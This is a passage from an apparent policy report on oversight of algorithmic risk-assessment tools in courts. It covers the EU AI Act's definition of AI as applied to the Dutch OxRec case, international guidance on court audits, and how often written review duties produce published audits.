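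National authorities will do most of this work. The Commission's AI Office will have exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, but not for those that help administer justice. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, will be able to get documents through the national authority. They could use these documents to investigate a tool even if the court had noticed nothing wrong.

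### The Dutch dispute over whether a formula is AI

These duties apply only to AI tools. The Dutch inspectors decided that OxRec was AI but that the three tools used in sexual offence cases weren't. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither conclusion is as certain as the inspectors suggested.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. Such a system may keep learning after deployment but doesn't have to, and most machine learning systems in use today don't. The probation services were therefore wrong to think that OxRec fell outside the Act just because its formula stays the same.

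The harder question is what "infer" means. The inspectors reasoned that OxRec's developers had used data on Swedish prisoners to work out how each risk factor relates to reoffending, so a computer had learned the relationship from examples, as in machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines support this broad reading, but they aren't binding.

The main argument on the other side is that OxRec does not infer, if the word is read narrowly. Its developers chose the risk factors and decided how those factors could combine, and the statistical method only calculated the weights. A neural network, which is a more complex kind of model, would count as inferring on this reading because it might identify young people with many convictions as a separate risk group without its developers specifying that combination.

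Bijlsma and colleagues point out that this doesn't separate statistics neatly from AI. Naive Bayes, a simple method often used in spam filters, also only calculates weights within a structure that people have chosen, yet computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Whether a method is called statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on who uses it and why. OxRec is meant to predict what individuals will do, so it fits the Act's definition fairly well.

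The inspectors' treatment of the other three tools is harder to defend. They said the tools did not infer anything because people had devised the scoring rules. But those rules are also based on statistical research, and the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for programs that sort or filter a database. Some risk assessment tools can also be filled in on paper, and then they aren't machine-based. A service could therefore avoid the Act by going back to paper forms, which would be a bad result because US prison staff made many mistakes when they scored PATTERN by hand.

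A broad definition of AI could bring ordinary statistics in education, finance and medicine under the EU AI Act, while a narrow one could leave out formulas that affect people's liberty, even though the Act lists predictions of reoffending as high-risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union will have to decide, and until it does, authorities in 27 countries may reach different conclusions about the same kind of tool. The Dutch data protection authority, which a draft law would put in charge of high-risk systems, could at least settle on one approach for the Netherlands.

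Whether a lawyer calls the software AI shouldn't matter much to a court deciding what to review, because swapped formulas would give people the wrong scores either way.

### International guidance for courts

International bodies have also told courts to keep checking their tools, but in less binding terms. The principles in UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals include human oversight and auditability, which means keeping a system open to examination. The 2018 ethical charter from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's justice commission, called on authorities to allow external audits. The US National Center for State Courts' advice to let people report translation errors isn't binding either.

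The *Judicial AI Assessment Tool for Courts* advises courts to agree with technical staff and the vendor on a timetable for periodic assessments, then work through a yes-or-no checklist. Courts also have to plan how to stop the AI tool safely and decide whether to let it retrain on new data.

Its rule for pausing a tool depends on who has to fix the problem. If the checklist reveals a shortcoming on the court's side, the court must pause the tool until it has fixed the problem. If the vendor has to act, the court must seek a suitable response "in due time", with no automatic pause. A faulty update from the vendor could harm just as many people as a mistake by court staff, so it would be safer to base the decision to pause on how serious the fault is.

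### Written duties and published reviews

A written duty to review a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish a review.

| Tool or rule | Written duty | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Yearly review and validation | Four reports, with none after August 2024 listed by January 2026 |
| OxRec | No plan for periodic validation | One government inspection |
| COMPAS in Broward County | None that led to ProPublica's audit | An outside audit, with data and code |
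| RisCanvi | None that led to Eticas's audit | An outside audit |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Audits and monitoring of high-risk systems | A survey of judges, which did not measure errors |
| California's rule 10.430 | A policy for each court that allows generative AI | No error figures required |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring by providers and deployers | Main duties not yet in force |

People with no specific duty to examine the tool carried out several of the most informative audits in this table. Those audits therefore depended largely on a journalist or inspector taking an interest. PATTERN is the clearest case of a legal duty that led to detailed public reports.

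New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that a duty to publish can also fail. Employers that use certain automated tools must have them audited for bias every year. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study that found that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report, and that 96% of the published audits showed passing results. Employers with poor results may have chosen not to publish them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about tools without published audits.

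If a court system published the date when each tool's next report was due, the public would at least notice a missing one.
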